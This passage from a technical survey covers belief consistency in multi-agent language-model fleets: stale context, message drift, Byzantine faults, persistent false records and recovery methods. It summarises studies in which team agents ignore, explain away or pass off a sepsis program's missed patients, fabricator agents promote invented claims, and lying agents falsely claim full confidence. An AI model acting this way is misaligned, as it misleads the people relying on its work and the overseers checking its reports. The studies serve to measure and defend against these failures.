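A notice that a copy is invalid may arrive late, so it is also useful to limit the use of old copies. Parakhin lets no agent work from an outdated copy for more than K steps, but elsewhere the paper describes K as the number of *writes* an agent may have missed. The two can differ greatly, since an agent might take one long step while others write ten times.

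Parakhin reports that an automatic check of the rules, with three agents and K = 3, found no violations. But the printed rules let an agent read a valid copy any number of times, and a fifth read would break the printed condition. The version checked presumably had a further restriction. A designer could enforce the limit more directly by having software count an agent's steps since its last fetch and, once the count reaches K, block further steps until the agent fetches again.

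As with Dijkstra's ring, even an enforced limit on steps does not set a deadline. The limit also applies only to the stored copy, but the old text stays in the model's context after a fetch.

In simulations with four agents, the method used 84 to 95% fewer tokens than sending every document to every agent at every step. The simulations didn't run any language models, so they provide no evidence about the quality of the agents' work.

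### Telling an agent what changed

CoAgent, a system by Lyu and colleagues, handles outdated information in an agent's context by adding a correction. It records what each tool call reads and writes. If one agent reads a value and another then changes it, CoAgent can send the first agent a notice with the new value. The first agent decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected work.

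Lyu and colleagues tried several methods on the earlier case in which agent B copied a service's faulty software version just before agent A repaired the service.

| Method | Time | Version in B's copy | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Correct | No overlap |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | Faulty | B copied the version before the repair |
| Locks | 53.1 s | Correct | Each agent waited for the other until B had to start again |
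| Check at the end and retry | 63.7 s | Correct | B failed the check and repeated about 32 s of work |
| Notification | 32.8 s | Correct | B learned of the repair and changed one setting |

Across ten pairs of tasks designed to conflict, agents without coordination reached an acceptable result in only 13% of trials. Notification was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after the other and used 15% more tokens. Checking at the end and retrying was slightly slower than running them one after the other and used 83% more tokens.

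Retrying doesn't always take so much extra work. In the work on stale generation, Khan found that checking reads before saving added about 8% to token use on one workload and no clear overhead on the others. One likely reason is that a retry there repeats a single round of reading, generating and writing, whereas an agent in Lyu and colleagues' tests lost its whole task when a check failed.

Notices can also keep agents busy forever. Suppose x and y both start at 8. Agent 1 has to set x to half of y, and Agent 2 has to set y to half of x. If each agent responds to every change by the other, x becomes 4, y becomes 2, x becomes 1, and so on. CoAgent avoids this by ranking the agents at the start and notifying each agent only of changes by higher-ranked agents. If Agent 1 ranks first, it sets x to 4, Agent 2 sets y to 2, and both stop.

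Writes take effect immediately. If two agents' writes arrive in the wrong order, the software undoes them and reapplies them in order of the agents' rank. Nobody can undo a payment or an email, so the software holds these back until all higher-ranked agents have finished.

The resulting record is consistent because the agents could have produced the same one by working in turn. But nothing notifies Agent 1 that y has changed, so its context still contains the outdated value y = 8.

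The guarantee also depends on the agent correctly judging whether a notice matters. In 5 of 100 trials, an agent received a notice but misjudged it. The trials used DeepSeek v4 flash, a low-cost model, and Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to make fewer such errors.

### Central and decentralised teams

Giving each file a single owner prevents simultaneous writes, but not outdated reads. In the case above, agents A and B never wrote to the same item, but B's copy still ended up with the faulty version.

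*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares central and decentralised teams. In a central team, one agent assigns the work and combines the results, while agents in a decentralised team choose their own tasks. Mieczkowski and colleagues predicted from distributed computing theory that decentralised teams would exchange more messages, spend more rounds idle and have more file conflicts, rewrites and failed tests along the way. They expected a slow agent to hold back a central team more, because no other agent would take over its tasks.

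They gave teams of one to five agents coding projects with 20 subtasks each. All the agents in a team used the same model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. One experiment assigned the subtasks in advance, which removed most of the need to coordinate. Even then, dependencies between subtasks limited the benefit of a larger team. By Amdahl's law, if a share p of the work can run in parallel, s agents can speed it up by a factor of at most

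1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

With five agents, the theoretical limit on speedup is about 3.6 when 90% of the work can run in parallel and 1.2 when 20% can. The measured speedup on the most parallel projects averaged 2.19, well below the limit. On the most sequential projects, adding agents brought almost no speedup.

When the agents chose their own subtasks, they ran into the problems the theory predicts, including conflicting changes, communication overhead and delays from slow agents. A designer therefore has to weigh the conflicts in a decentralised team against the waiting in a centralised one. The best choice probably depends on how often the agents need the same files and how much their speeds differ.

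### Identical copies of a false statement

Suppose the payments agents share a status page through a CRDT. Agent 2 reads the probe every five minutes, judges the database by the probe alone, and updates the page after each reading. Agent 1 reads the page at 09:10. The database recovers at 09:11, as in the earlier timeline, and Agent 2 corrects the page at 09:15.

| Time | Database | Every copy of the page | Agent 1's context |
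|---|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | Unhealthy | "Unhealthy" | "Unhealthy" |
| 09:12 | Healthy | "Unhealthy" | "Unhealthy" |
| 09:16 | Healthy | "Healthy" | "Unhealthy" |

The storage system keeps all copies of the page identical at all three times, but this doesn't ensure that the page is true or that an agent's beliefs match it. At 09:12 the page is false. By 09:16 the page is correct, but Agent 1 is still wrong because it last read the page at 09:10.

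Agent 1 can reload the page before it decides about refunds. Its context then contains "unhealthy" from 09:10 and "healthy" from 09:16, and its decision depends on which one the model uses.

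## How far language-model agents behave like fixed rules

Dung and colleagues' convergence proof assumes that agents replace old claims with new ones, always draw the right conclusion from the right inputs, and pass it on unchanged. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that language-model agents break such assumptions because their output is partly random, their messages have no guaranteed format, and meaning can drift from message to message.

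### Same input, same output

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. At a setting called temperature zero, it always picks the most likely token, so identical requests should get identical answers. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), the older model gpt-4o-mini still gave different outputs about a quarter of the time.

The same prompt can produce different outputs partly because servers process several users' requests together. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the other requests in a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give slightly different totals, which occasionally changes which token is most likely.

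*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates another cause of varying output. To save time, servers reuse calculations from earlier requests that began with the same text. The study ran 80 tool-using tasks at temperature zero, one request at a time. With reuse off, repeated runs matched in every token. With reuse on, Qwen2.5-7B's runs differed from those without reuse in 37.4% of tasks, and a compressed version's differed in 82.5%. When the researchers restored the saved calculations to the same state, the runs matched again. The server was following a fixed rule, but part of its input was stored data that was not in the requests and that agents could not observe. A proof of convergence would have to include that data in the system's state, as it would messages in transit.

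A single changed token can alter a tool call and therefore everything the agent reads afterwards, but runs with different wording can still reach the same conclusion. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that differences between runs matter only if they are relevant to the process. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), numerical variation is negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. An agent that reads "the probe reports a fault" should therefore reach the same conclusion nearly every time, while an agent that weighs ambiguous evidence may reach different conclusions from identical inputs. An operator can check how consistent an agent is by giving it the same inputs many times and comparing its conclusions.

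### Meaning across handoffs

*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) tested how well facts survive when agents pass them on. Each brief contained twelve facts, such as who owned a job and when it was due. Six agents rewrote the brief in turn, and each saw only the previous agent's version. The table shows the share of facts a reader could still recover, for three of the five message formats.

| Format | Strong model, after six handoffs | Weak model, after one | Weak model, after six |
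|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, with an instruction to keep every fact exact | 100% | 96.2% | 81.7% |
| JSON, a structured format, with fixed fields | 99.7% | 80.0% | 75.3% |
| A plain list of names and values | 97.7% | 76.5% | 62.3% |

The strong model was DeepSeek-v4-flash, and the weak one had only 1.5 billion parameters. The strong model's losses were small and occurred mostly when the first agent converted the brief to the new format, so they didn't build up from one handoff to the next. The weak model lost many facts in the conversion to JSON but few afterwards.

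Agents that pass on facts faithfully also pass on errors. In chains of the weak model, Zeng replaced one owner's name with a false one after the third handoff. The false name survived the remaining three handoffs in 83 to 100% of chains, depending on the format, about as often as the true name survived in untouched chains. The error didn't detectably damage the other eleven facts. The later agents couldn't have corrected the false name, because nothing else in the brief implied the right one.

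Zeng's agents were told to pass on everything, but meaning seems to drift more when agents rework what they receive. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found pervasive drift in a three-step pipeline that turned technical product reports into advertisements. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated an earlier "telephone game" with 15 agents and found that the message lost its meaning faster when the prompts no longer steered the agents towards accuracy.

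Agents that form their own view can partly undo a distortion. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), three commercial models in a chain judged whether voters should recall a Taiwanese official, and each passed on only its stance and a reason. Comments planted in the first model's material shifted its stance. The shift shrank by 54% over two handoffs when the later models didn't see those comments, and by less when every model saw them.

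### Replacing an old belief

Suppose a user tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. The second remark makes the first outdated without contradicting it. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios of this kind, hid them in up to 150,000 tokens of conversation, and asked about each one in three ways. The table shows the share of correct responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the nine language models they tested.

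| Type of question | The fact itself changed | Another fact changed and made it outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact still holds | 92% | 69% |
| Takes the old fact for granted | 30% | 14% |
| Mentions neither fact but depends on the current one | 71% | 55% |

These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may well do better. The weakness in the middle row matters for fleets because agents also ask each other questions. If Agent 3 asks Agent 1 how long payments will keep failing, it repeats the old claim that they are failing. Agent 1 might then estimate a time even though it has already received news that the database has recovered.

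Separate memory software didn't reliably help. LightMem, the best existing system in the study, retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the questions in the first two rows, but it ranked the old information first for more than 84% of them. Chao and colleagues built a prototype that checks each new piece of information against older entries and marks the ones it makes outdated. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, this raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The prototype does roughly what Dung and colleagues' agents do when they delete old inputs, except that a language model judges which entries are outdated.

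How reliably an agent's memory software replaces outdated information depends on the model. *StaleBench* (2026) tested the memory software Mem0 with two models. The current value came first in 79.3% of searches with the larger model and 58.7% with the smaller one. The smaller model sometimes labelled an entry as updated without rewriting its text, so an old claim can remain even when the log shows a successful update.

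An agent can also be badly wrong before it reaches the right answer. Bezerra and Yamazaki (2026), in *A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating*, gave four small open models a series of reports from robots and sensors, some of them late, outdated or contradictory. After each report, they compared each model's belief with the one the evidence supported. They found large temporary errors that a test of the final answer would have missed. In a fleet, other agents may act on such an error before the agent corrects it.

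### Reporting what others need

Dung and colleagues' agents send every conclusion that another agent needs, but language-model agents often leave out facts that only they have. *Consilience* (2026) describes HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks by Yuxuan Li, Aoi Naito and Hirokazu Shirado, based on experiments with human groups. In each task, all the agents know the same facts favouring a wrong option, and each also has a private clue. They can identify the right option only by combining their clues. Human groups spend too much of the discussion on what everyone already knows, and language-model groups show many of the same failures.

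*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) tested several methods on these tasks with four agents built on Qwen3.8-27B. Agents that simply voted mostly chose the wrong option, and debate usually did somewhat better. When the agents forwarded their facts to one another, they were right 95.9% of the time, compared with 94.2% for a single agent that had all the facts and the same token budget. This supports the lesson from internet routing that exchanging observations is often safer than exchanging conclusions.

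In HiddenBench every agent already has its clue, but in real work an agent first has to find the information. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all built on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to meet both goals, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide which goal to give up.

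The teams' programs missed more patients. The table shows how many percentage points lower their share of detected cases was than a single agent's.

| Model | Team's shortfall |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 |

Srinivasan and colleagues used a language model to read the transcripts. In Mythos Preview's runs, for example, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients and, if they noticed, to try to fix it. Some agents ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to someone else. Across all five models, these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. This is strong evidence that the differences caused the advantage, but not proof.

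A group chat and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and to make one coder responsible for the whole program's safety and allow that coder to change any file.

The evidence is weaker for a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview's team scored only 3 points below a single agent, while the other models' teams scored 12 to 17 points below. Opus 4.7 was the only model for which part of the gap was consistently explained by testing, noticing and fixing. A single agent's behaviour, or a team's on another task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave.

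The sepsis task shows a limit of the superagent comparison. Any of the nine agents could have run the finished program on real data, so the superagent would have known that the program missed patients. But the manager had divided the work into eight parts, and testing the whole program wasn't one of them. No agent had seen the problem, so communication between the agents couldn't have revealed it.

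### Reaching and keeping agreement

The simplest classical task requires agents to agree on a number. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent a random starting number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to settle on one of these numbers within 50 rounds. Every message reached every agent, and no agent had a reason to prefer one number over another. The rule "adopt the highest number you can read" would solve this in one round.

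Groups made up only of honest agents succeeded in 41.6% of 600 runs. The success rate was 67.4% for groups built on Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for those built on the smaller Qwen3-8B. It fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Most of the failed groups ran out of time. When the prompt no longer mentioned that faulty agents might be present, Qwen3-14B's success rate rose from 59.1% to 75.4%, although neither case included any faulty agents.

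Berdoz and colleagues note that coordination was also worse in larger networks on AgentsNet, a 2025 benchmark by Florian Grötschla and colleagues. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) explains that one AgentsNet task is graph colouring, in which each agent must choose a colour that none of its neighbours has. The number of colours is always one more than the largest number of neighbours any agent has, so a valid solution exists and a conflict means that coordination failed.

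The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better at both tasks. But when a simple rule is enough, running it in ordinary software is safer than having a language model follow it.

On reasoning problems, agents have good reason to change their answers, so an early majority may not last. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents first answer 17, 17 and 13, then answer 13, 17 and 13 after reading each other's reasoning. A vote in the first round would have accepted 17, which was wrong. In the paper's tests with GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, the time to converge depended on the task.

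| Task | Average rounds to converge |
|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 2.0 |
| Questions from many subjects (MMLU) | 2.3 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 4.1 |

Ruan and colleagues designed a protocol that accepts an answer only after enough agents have given it for several rounds in a row. With three agents on school mathematics, accepting the first agreement gave 85% accuracy. Waiting for a second round of agreement raised this to about 98%, and waiting for a third or fourth took longer without improving it.

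The proof that accepted answers never get worse assumes that an agent that reads several solutions always produces one at least as good as the best of them. The paper's own data contradict this. After reading DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the competition problems, the weaker Llama 3.1 8B improved from 3% to 54.4%. DeepSeek-R1 had solved 70%, so the weaker agent must sometimes have read a correct solution and still given a wrong answer. Exchanging solutions usually helps, but the proof requires the assumption to hold every time.

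### From a guarantee to an error rate

If agents follow their rules only with some probability, an exact guarantee of correctness is out of reach, but it may still be possible to calculate how often they are wrong. Suppose that in each round a correct belief becomes wrong with probability ε and a wrong belief gets repaired with probability r. If a share w of the fleet's beliefs is wrong now, the expected share after the next round is

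w′ = (1 − r)w + ε(1 − w).

In the long run, the number of new errors equals the number of repairs, so ε(1 − w) = rw and therefore

w = ε/(ε + r).

With ε = 0.01 and r = 0.2, the long-run share of wrong beliefs is about 4.8%. On average, a belief stays right for 100 rounds and then wrong for 5. The gap between the current share and the long-run share is multiplied by 1 − ε − r, here 0.79, each round, whatever the starting share.

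| Round | Wrong beliefs if all start wrong | Wrong beliefs if all start right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 34% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 14% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| Long run | 4.8% | 4.8% |

The first column of results resembles convergence, since the fleet recovers from any start. In the second, closure fails, because a fleet that starts with every belief right doesn't stay that way. This is weaker than the probabilistic stabilisation of Herman's ring, which stays in legitimate states once it has reached one. Closure would guarantee that the fleet stays right, but here each belief is right only about 95% of the time. All the beliefs are right at once much less often. If errors are independent, ten beliefs are all right 61% of the time, and a hundred less than 1%.

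Halving ε has the same long-run effect as doubling r, because only their ratio matters. Either change would reduce the share of wrong beliefs to 2.4%. Checking beliefs twice as often may be easier than making a model half as error-prone.

However, the repairs have to come from evidence. Suppose that agents never look at the environment, and each agent sometimes asks another agent, chosen at random, and adopts its answer. On average, copying makes as many right beliefs wrong as wrong beliefs right, so it doesn't change the share of wrong beliefs. New errors still arrive at 1% per round and nothing offsets them, so half the beliefs would be wrong after about 69 rounds, and eventually nearly all of them.

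### Agents that stay faulty

The calculation assumes that any agent's error can be repaired. Dijkstra's theory doesn't cover persistent faults, such as an agent that always misreports. Computer scientists call an agent *Byzantine* if it can behave in any way, including telling different agents different things.

The classical result, which Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, apply to language models, is that N agents can be sure of exact agreement despite B Byzantine ones if and only if

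N ≥ 3B + 1.

The agents can be sure of agreeing only if fewer than one third of them are faulty. Three agents can't tolerate even one liar. If Agent 2 tells Agent 1 that the database is healthy, but Agent 3 says that Agent 2 told it the opposite, Agent 1 can't tell which of them is lying. With a fourth agent, the honest agents can compare what Agent 2 told each of them and go with the majority. If Agent 2 is honest, a single liar can't outvote the two true reports. If Agent 2 is the liar, the other three all have the same list of reports, so they make the same choice.

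Dolev and Hoch (2007), in *Byzantine Self-Stabilizing Pulse in a Bounded-Delay Model*, combine this with self-stabilisation. Their agents have to send out a signal at regular intervals and at nearly the same time, even if a fault has scrambled every agent's memory and some agents keep lying. Their algorithm converges from any starting state under four conditions:

- Fewer than one third of the agents are faulty.
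- Honest agents receive and process each other's messages within a known time d.
- Each receiver can verify who sent a message.
- No fault can change the program or its constants, such as the number of agents.

More agents may fail during a large disturbance, but recovery starts only once the conditions hold again. Dolev and Hoch rule out unlimited delays because agents facing such delays couldn't overcome even one crash, which is a much milder fault than lying.

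The method can also be slow. Its agreement procedure can take up to 7(2f + 3)d with f faulty agents. With one faulty agent among four and a d of two minutes, that limit is 70 minutes.

If all honest agents start the agreement procedure with the same value, they keep it, whether or not it matches the environment.

Language-model agents can fail well inside the safe region. Anand and Pappas asked 15 honest agents, built on the small model Llama 3.2 3B, to agree on a number while lying agents tried to prevent agreement. With two liars, far below the limit, the honest agents agreed in one run out of ten at the standard temperature. They then added a classical filter, ordinary software that removes the highest and lowest proposals before an agent sees the rest, and the honest agents agreed in all ten runs.

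Even with no liars, a filter that removed the six highest and six lowest proposals raised agreement from six of ten runs to all ten, presumably because the remaining proposals were closer together. But the liars in these tests always proposed extreme numbers, which the filter is designed to remove. A liar that stayed within the honest agents' range could get past it.

Answers in words have no numerical order, so agents can't discard the highest and lowest and need another way to choose which to ignore. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods in groups of seven agents, made up of four strong agents, two weak ones and one that lied and always claimed full confidence. On 30 common-sense questions, with every agent connected to every other, weighting each answer by the sender's stated confidence reduced the agents' average accuracy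 from 69.0% to 14.3%. Accuracy stayed at 69.5% when each agent instead scored the answers it received and ignored up to three of those it rated below its own.

### Errors that copies share

The one-third limit applies to the number of faulty agents, whatever caused their faults. If every agent in a fleet is a copy of one model and that model misreads a certain kind of log, all of them become faulty when such a log arrives, and the fleet exceeds the limit. The agents in Lee and colleagues' second method score answers with their own model, so a copy that makes the mistake is likely to give good scores to other agents' answers that contain it.

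Voting helps little in this case, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose there are two fleets, and each agent in them gets 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. In the first fleet, the errors are independent. In the second, all copies are wrong together on 5% of the questions, and their other errors are independent.

| Agents voting | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, half of errors shared |
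|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 5.0% |
| 1,001 | Practically 0% | 5.0% |

In the second fleet, no number of votes reduces the error below 5%, because the agents all give the same wrong answer to those 5% of questions. Waiting for the agreement to last several rounds doesn't help, since all the copies can keep repeating the same mistake.

Ruan and colleagues' results fit this pattern. When they increased a group of identical Qwen3-8B agents from three to seven, accuracy on school mathematics rose only from 88.3% to 90%. If the agents' errors had been independent, accuracy should have risen more. A team of different models scored 97% on the same benchmark, compared with 93% for its best member. Different models may share fewer errors, but the team's members also read each other's reasoning, which could explain part of the gain.

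Even different models can make the same error if they rely on the same source, as the payments agents do with their single probe. A second probe that tests the database in another way, or a small real payment sent through it, would provide new evidence.

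## Recovering from errors in shared records

When many agents read the same record, one false entry can mislead all of them, and comparing their answers won't reveal the error. A direct test, based on self-stabilisation, is to put a false entry into the record, stop interfering, and see whether the fleet corrects it. A single planted entry is a transient fault, so a self-stabilising fleet would always recover from it.

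### False entries that nobody removes

The closest test on a whole fleet comes from Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*. They invented 540 false claims, each assigning something to the wrong category. They instructed some agents, the fabricators, to promote a claim and gave the honest agents no instruction either way. In each round, every agent searched a shared simulated web, read its neighbours' messages, took a position on the claim and updated a private memory. Fabricators published articles supporting the claim, and so did honest agents that had accepted it.

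In the worst case, 96.0% of honest agents accepted the false claims. When the fabricators then stopped sending messages and articles, but their old articles and the agents' memories remained, acceptance barely declined. Targeted corrections worked better than precautions. Interventions cut acceptance from 84.4% to as little as 27.8%, but none eliminated it.

Honest agents create a feedback loop when they publish claims they have accepted. This loop can't fully explain the high acceptance of false claims, which persisted even when honest agents never published. The fabricators' articles still appeared in searches, and no articles were deleted. The agents also had no equivalent of the database's probe, with which they could have detected false claims.

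A false record can be just as persistent in one agent's memory. Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *StateWise*, gave a coding agent a wrong record, such as a note that a protected branch of a project was unprotected. They then ran 32 sequences of four tasks, with only the memory carrying over between tasks. The agent got none of the first tasks right and 1.0% of the later ones. With a correct record, it got more than 90% of both right.

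*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) tests how much damage a single wrong entry can do. An agent built on Qwen3-235B worked through a project with 15 steps, such as asking for quotes and choosing a vendor. Separate software recorded the status of each step, supplied the agent with the implications of that status, and blocked actions that contradicted it. A run succeeded only if the agent carried out every permitted request exactly once and did nothing else. The researchers then corrupted the software's record at random.

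| Average number of corruptions per run | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 0.8 | 72% |
| 2 | 41% |
| 6.5 | 6% |

All 12 runs in which the only corruption was a false "done" mark failed. When a true "done" mark was lost, 7 of 14 runs failed, and when a dependency between steps was lost, none of 16 did. The agent usually missed a step because it followed the false message that the step was already done. Nobody then carries out the step, so no result appears that could contradict the record.

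### Errors that agents correct unaided

Agents are better at correcting their own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs in which single agents used websites and desktop programs. The agents made 1,403 errors and recovered from 725 of them (52%) without outside help. They recovered from 54.8% of errors on one set of computer tasks and 32.8% on a set of web tasks. The median recovery took two steps on the first set and three on the second, although the slowest took 78.

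In one run, an agent typed a departure airport into the browser's address bar instead of the airline's form. It noticed the mistake one step later and returned to the airline's site three steps after that. The screen shows the result of an action like this almost at once. A false note in a shared memory often produces no such sign, so these recovery rates probably don't apply to it.

Agents that recovered from only some of their errors completed about as few tasks (18.0%) as agents that recovered from none (20.6%), while agents that recovered from every error completed 60.0%. Part of this difference may be because easier tasks are easier both to recover in and to complete. The agents used older models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which recovered from 45.6% of its errors, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which recovered from 65.9%. Newer models may do better.

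### Showing the original problem again

An agent can correct a wrong result it receives only if it can work out the right one. *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *re-derivability* for how much of what an agent needs it can rebuild from the original problem.

In their experiment, four agents solved arithmetic word problems in sequence. The first extracted the facts, the second set up the calculation, the third computed the answer and the fourth formatted it. By default, each later agent saw only the previous agent's output. The researchers inserted a false intermediate step and a wrong answer into the first agent's output, and showed the original problem to none, one, two or all three of the later agents. Every condition used the same 120 problems and had a matching version without the inserted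 errors.

*Retention* is the accuracy with the fault divided by the accuracy without it, when the same number of later agents see the problem in both cases. A retention of 100% would mean the fault did not reduce accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy with the fault, no later agent sees the problem | Accuracy with the fault, all three see it | Retention, none see it | Retention, all three see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
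| Qwen3-14B | 20.8% | 60.0% | 37% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.0% | 57.5% | 29% | 71% |
| Phi-4 | 19.2% | 58.3% | 23% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 36.7% | 67% | 96% |

Showing the problem again raised accuracy by 23.3 to 39.2 percentage points. Llama's high retention is misleading because, when no later agent saw the problem, it solved only 20% of the problems even without the fault. The fault did not detectably lower Llama's accuracy, so only the other three models' results are evidence about recovery from the fault.

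Most of the gain came from the agent directly after the fault. When only that agent saw the problem, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 53.3%, and token use rose by about 60 on a total of roughly 920.

The longer prompt could have helped for some other reason, so Bu and colleagues also replaced words of the problem with blanks, which removed content but kept the prompt about the same length. With every word blank, retention on Qwen3-14B was only 22%. It rose as more words became visible, and the other models showed the same pattern.

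Passing on the full message history did not have the same effect. The history contained every earlier agent's output but not the problem, so it began with the faulty output. When the fault was present, Qwen3-14B solved 21.7% of problems with the full history and 20.8% without it. Showing the problem as well raised retention to between 66% and 71% on all four models. Agents can use the problem as an observation, whereas the history gives them more claims based on the same error.

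On Qwen3-14B, showing the problem to all three later agents raised accuracy by 30.0 points even without a fault, because splitting up the work had already lost information. On Phi-4, it helped only when there was a fault. Qwen3-14B solved 83.3% of the problems when given each one whole in a single call, more than the chain solved in any condition with the fault. For problems this small, it would have been better not to split the work.

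The models were small and ran with reasoning mode off, and the problems were arithmetic with answers that software could check. The chain had no loops, and each agent worked only once. In Dung and colleagues' model, by contrast, the first agent would keep sending its conclusions, so a corrected result would eventually replace the wrong one. The experiment therefore measures whether later agents can overcome a bad input, but not whether a continuously running fleet converges or what happens when a false claim returns to the agent that sent it.

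### Rebuilding and checking records

Software can sometimes rebuild a damaged record without using a model. In Zhang and colleagues' project, each completed step left a receipt in a log that the corruption did not touch. Recomputing the "done" marks from these receipts before every decision would have restored the right instruction or verdict in 409 of the 417 decisions that the corruption had changed. The other eight involved lost dependencies, which the receipts didn't record. The researchers calculated these figures from saved runs and did not rerun the agent after the repairs.

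A "done" mark is a claim that can be derived from a receipt, which is closer to an observation. Dung and colleagues' agents likewise store only observations and inputs, and recompute everything else. The method depends on a trustworthy log, since a false receipt would produce a false "done" mark each time the mark is recomputed.

Repairing the record doesn't ensure that an agent uses it properly. On ten-step projects, the same agent succeeded in 55% of runs when it saw an accurate checklist, and in 98% when the software also gave instructions and rejected wrong actions.

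When no log exists, someone has to check the record against its subject. Peng and colleagues' StateWise does this before a coding agent takes any action with outside effects:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as overwriting a branch of a shared project.
2. The software removes or changes one relevant record at a time and has the model plan again. If the proposed action changes, it depends on that record.
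3. The software checks those records. It inspects the project for facts that a program can observe, and asks the developer about intentions.
4. It saves any correction in the memory and keeps the old entry as history.
5. The model plans again, and a separate check decides whether the new action may go ahead. If a necessary record remains unverified, the agent stops.

The main test used 150 coding tasks. In each, the researchers changed or removed a single record.

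| Record | Correct outcomes | Runs with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| False | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| False, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

Deleting the false record prevented most of the unsafe actions but restored little of the agent's ability to do the work, because the agent needed the information. StateWise did better than an ordinary agent with a correct record, presumably because its questions and final check also caught other mistakes.

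In a separate comparison, telling the agent to refresh its information was much less effective than using StateWise. The agent refreshed its information in 105 of 150 runs and reached a correct outcome in 42.0% of all runs, compared with 88.7% for StateWise. StateWise's corrections also lasted. In the four-task sequences, the agent got 92.7% of the later tasks right after StateWise had repaired the memory.

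These tests involved one agent, one defective record at a time and simulated replies from developers. In a fleet, another agent may already have copied the false record, and correcting the original doesn't correct the copy. Agents seem to rely on outdated information fairly often. In 100 coding sessions with real users, Peng and colleagues found 40 likely cases in which an agent kept following old information despite evidence against it.

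### Checking local consistency

StateWise can inspect the project or ask its developer. Designers of classical self-stabilising systems often had to manage with machines that could read only their neighbours. One of their methods is *local checking*:

1. The designer writes a condition for each machine and its neighbours, chosen so that the whole system is correct if every condition holds.
2. Each machine keeps testing its own condition.
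3. A machine whose condition fails changes its own value, or raises an alarm if it can't tell which value is wrong.

Suppose four machines in a line each store their distance from machine 0. Machine 0 always holds 0, and every other machine should hold one more than its left-hand neighbour. A fault leaves the numbers 0, 1, 7 and 3. Machine 2 compares its 7 with its neighbour's 1 and changes the 7 to 2, which makes all four numbers correct again. If machine 3 had acted first, it would have changed its correct 3 to 8, but it would have changed the 8 back to 3 once machine 2 held 2.

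This works because only the correct numbers satisfy all the conditions. The payments agents' false beliefs also satisfy their rules after the probe recovers, so checking those rules doesn't reveal the error. Requiring Agent 2's claim to match its latest probe reading would expose the error at 09:15.

Language-model checkers have the same weakness when they can see only other agents' work. Bu and colleagues added an inspector to their faulty chain. Accuracy rose to between 41.7% and 81.7%, depending on the model, when the inspector could see the original problem, but was between 5.8% and 20.8% when it could not. On both Qwen models, an inspector that could not see the problem made no difference to which problems the chain solved. When the chain had no fault, such an inspector lowered Phi-4's accuracy from 82.5% to 63.3%.

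Checks on what enters a shared memory have similar gaps. According to *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026), a falsehood can pass tests of agreement, consistency and source authority, and then end up in another agent's answer. Whether a claim was admitted depended more on the form of its second source than on whether the claim was true.

### Resetting the system

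A reset avoids the need to find the false entry, because it discards everything:

1. An operator, a timer or a machine that has detected a problem starts the reset.
2. The request spreads, and each machine stops its ordinary work.
3. Each machine deletes its state and loads a fixed starting state.
4. Once every machine has confirmed, they all resume. They reject any message sent before the reset.

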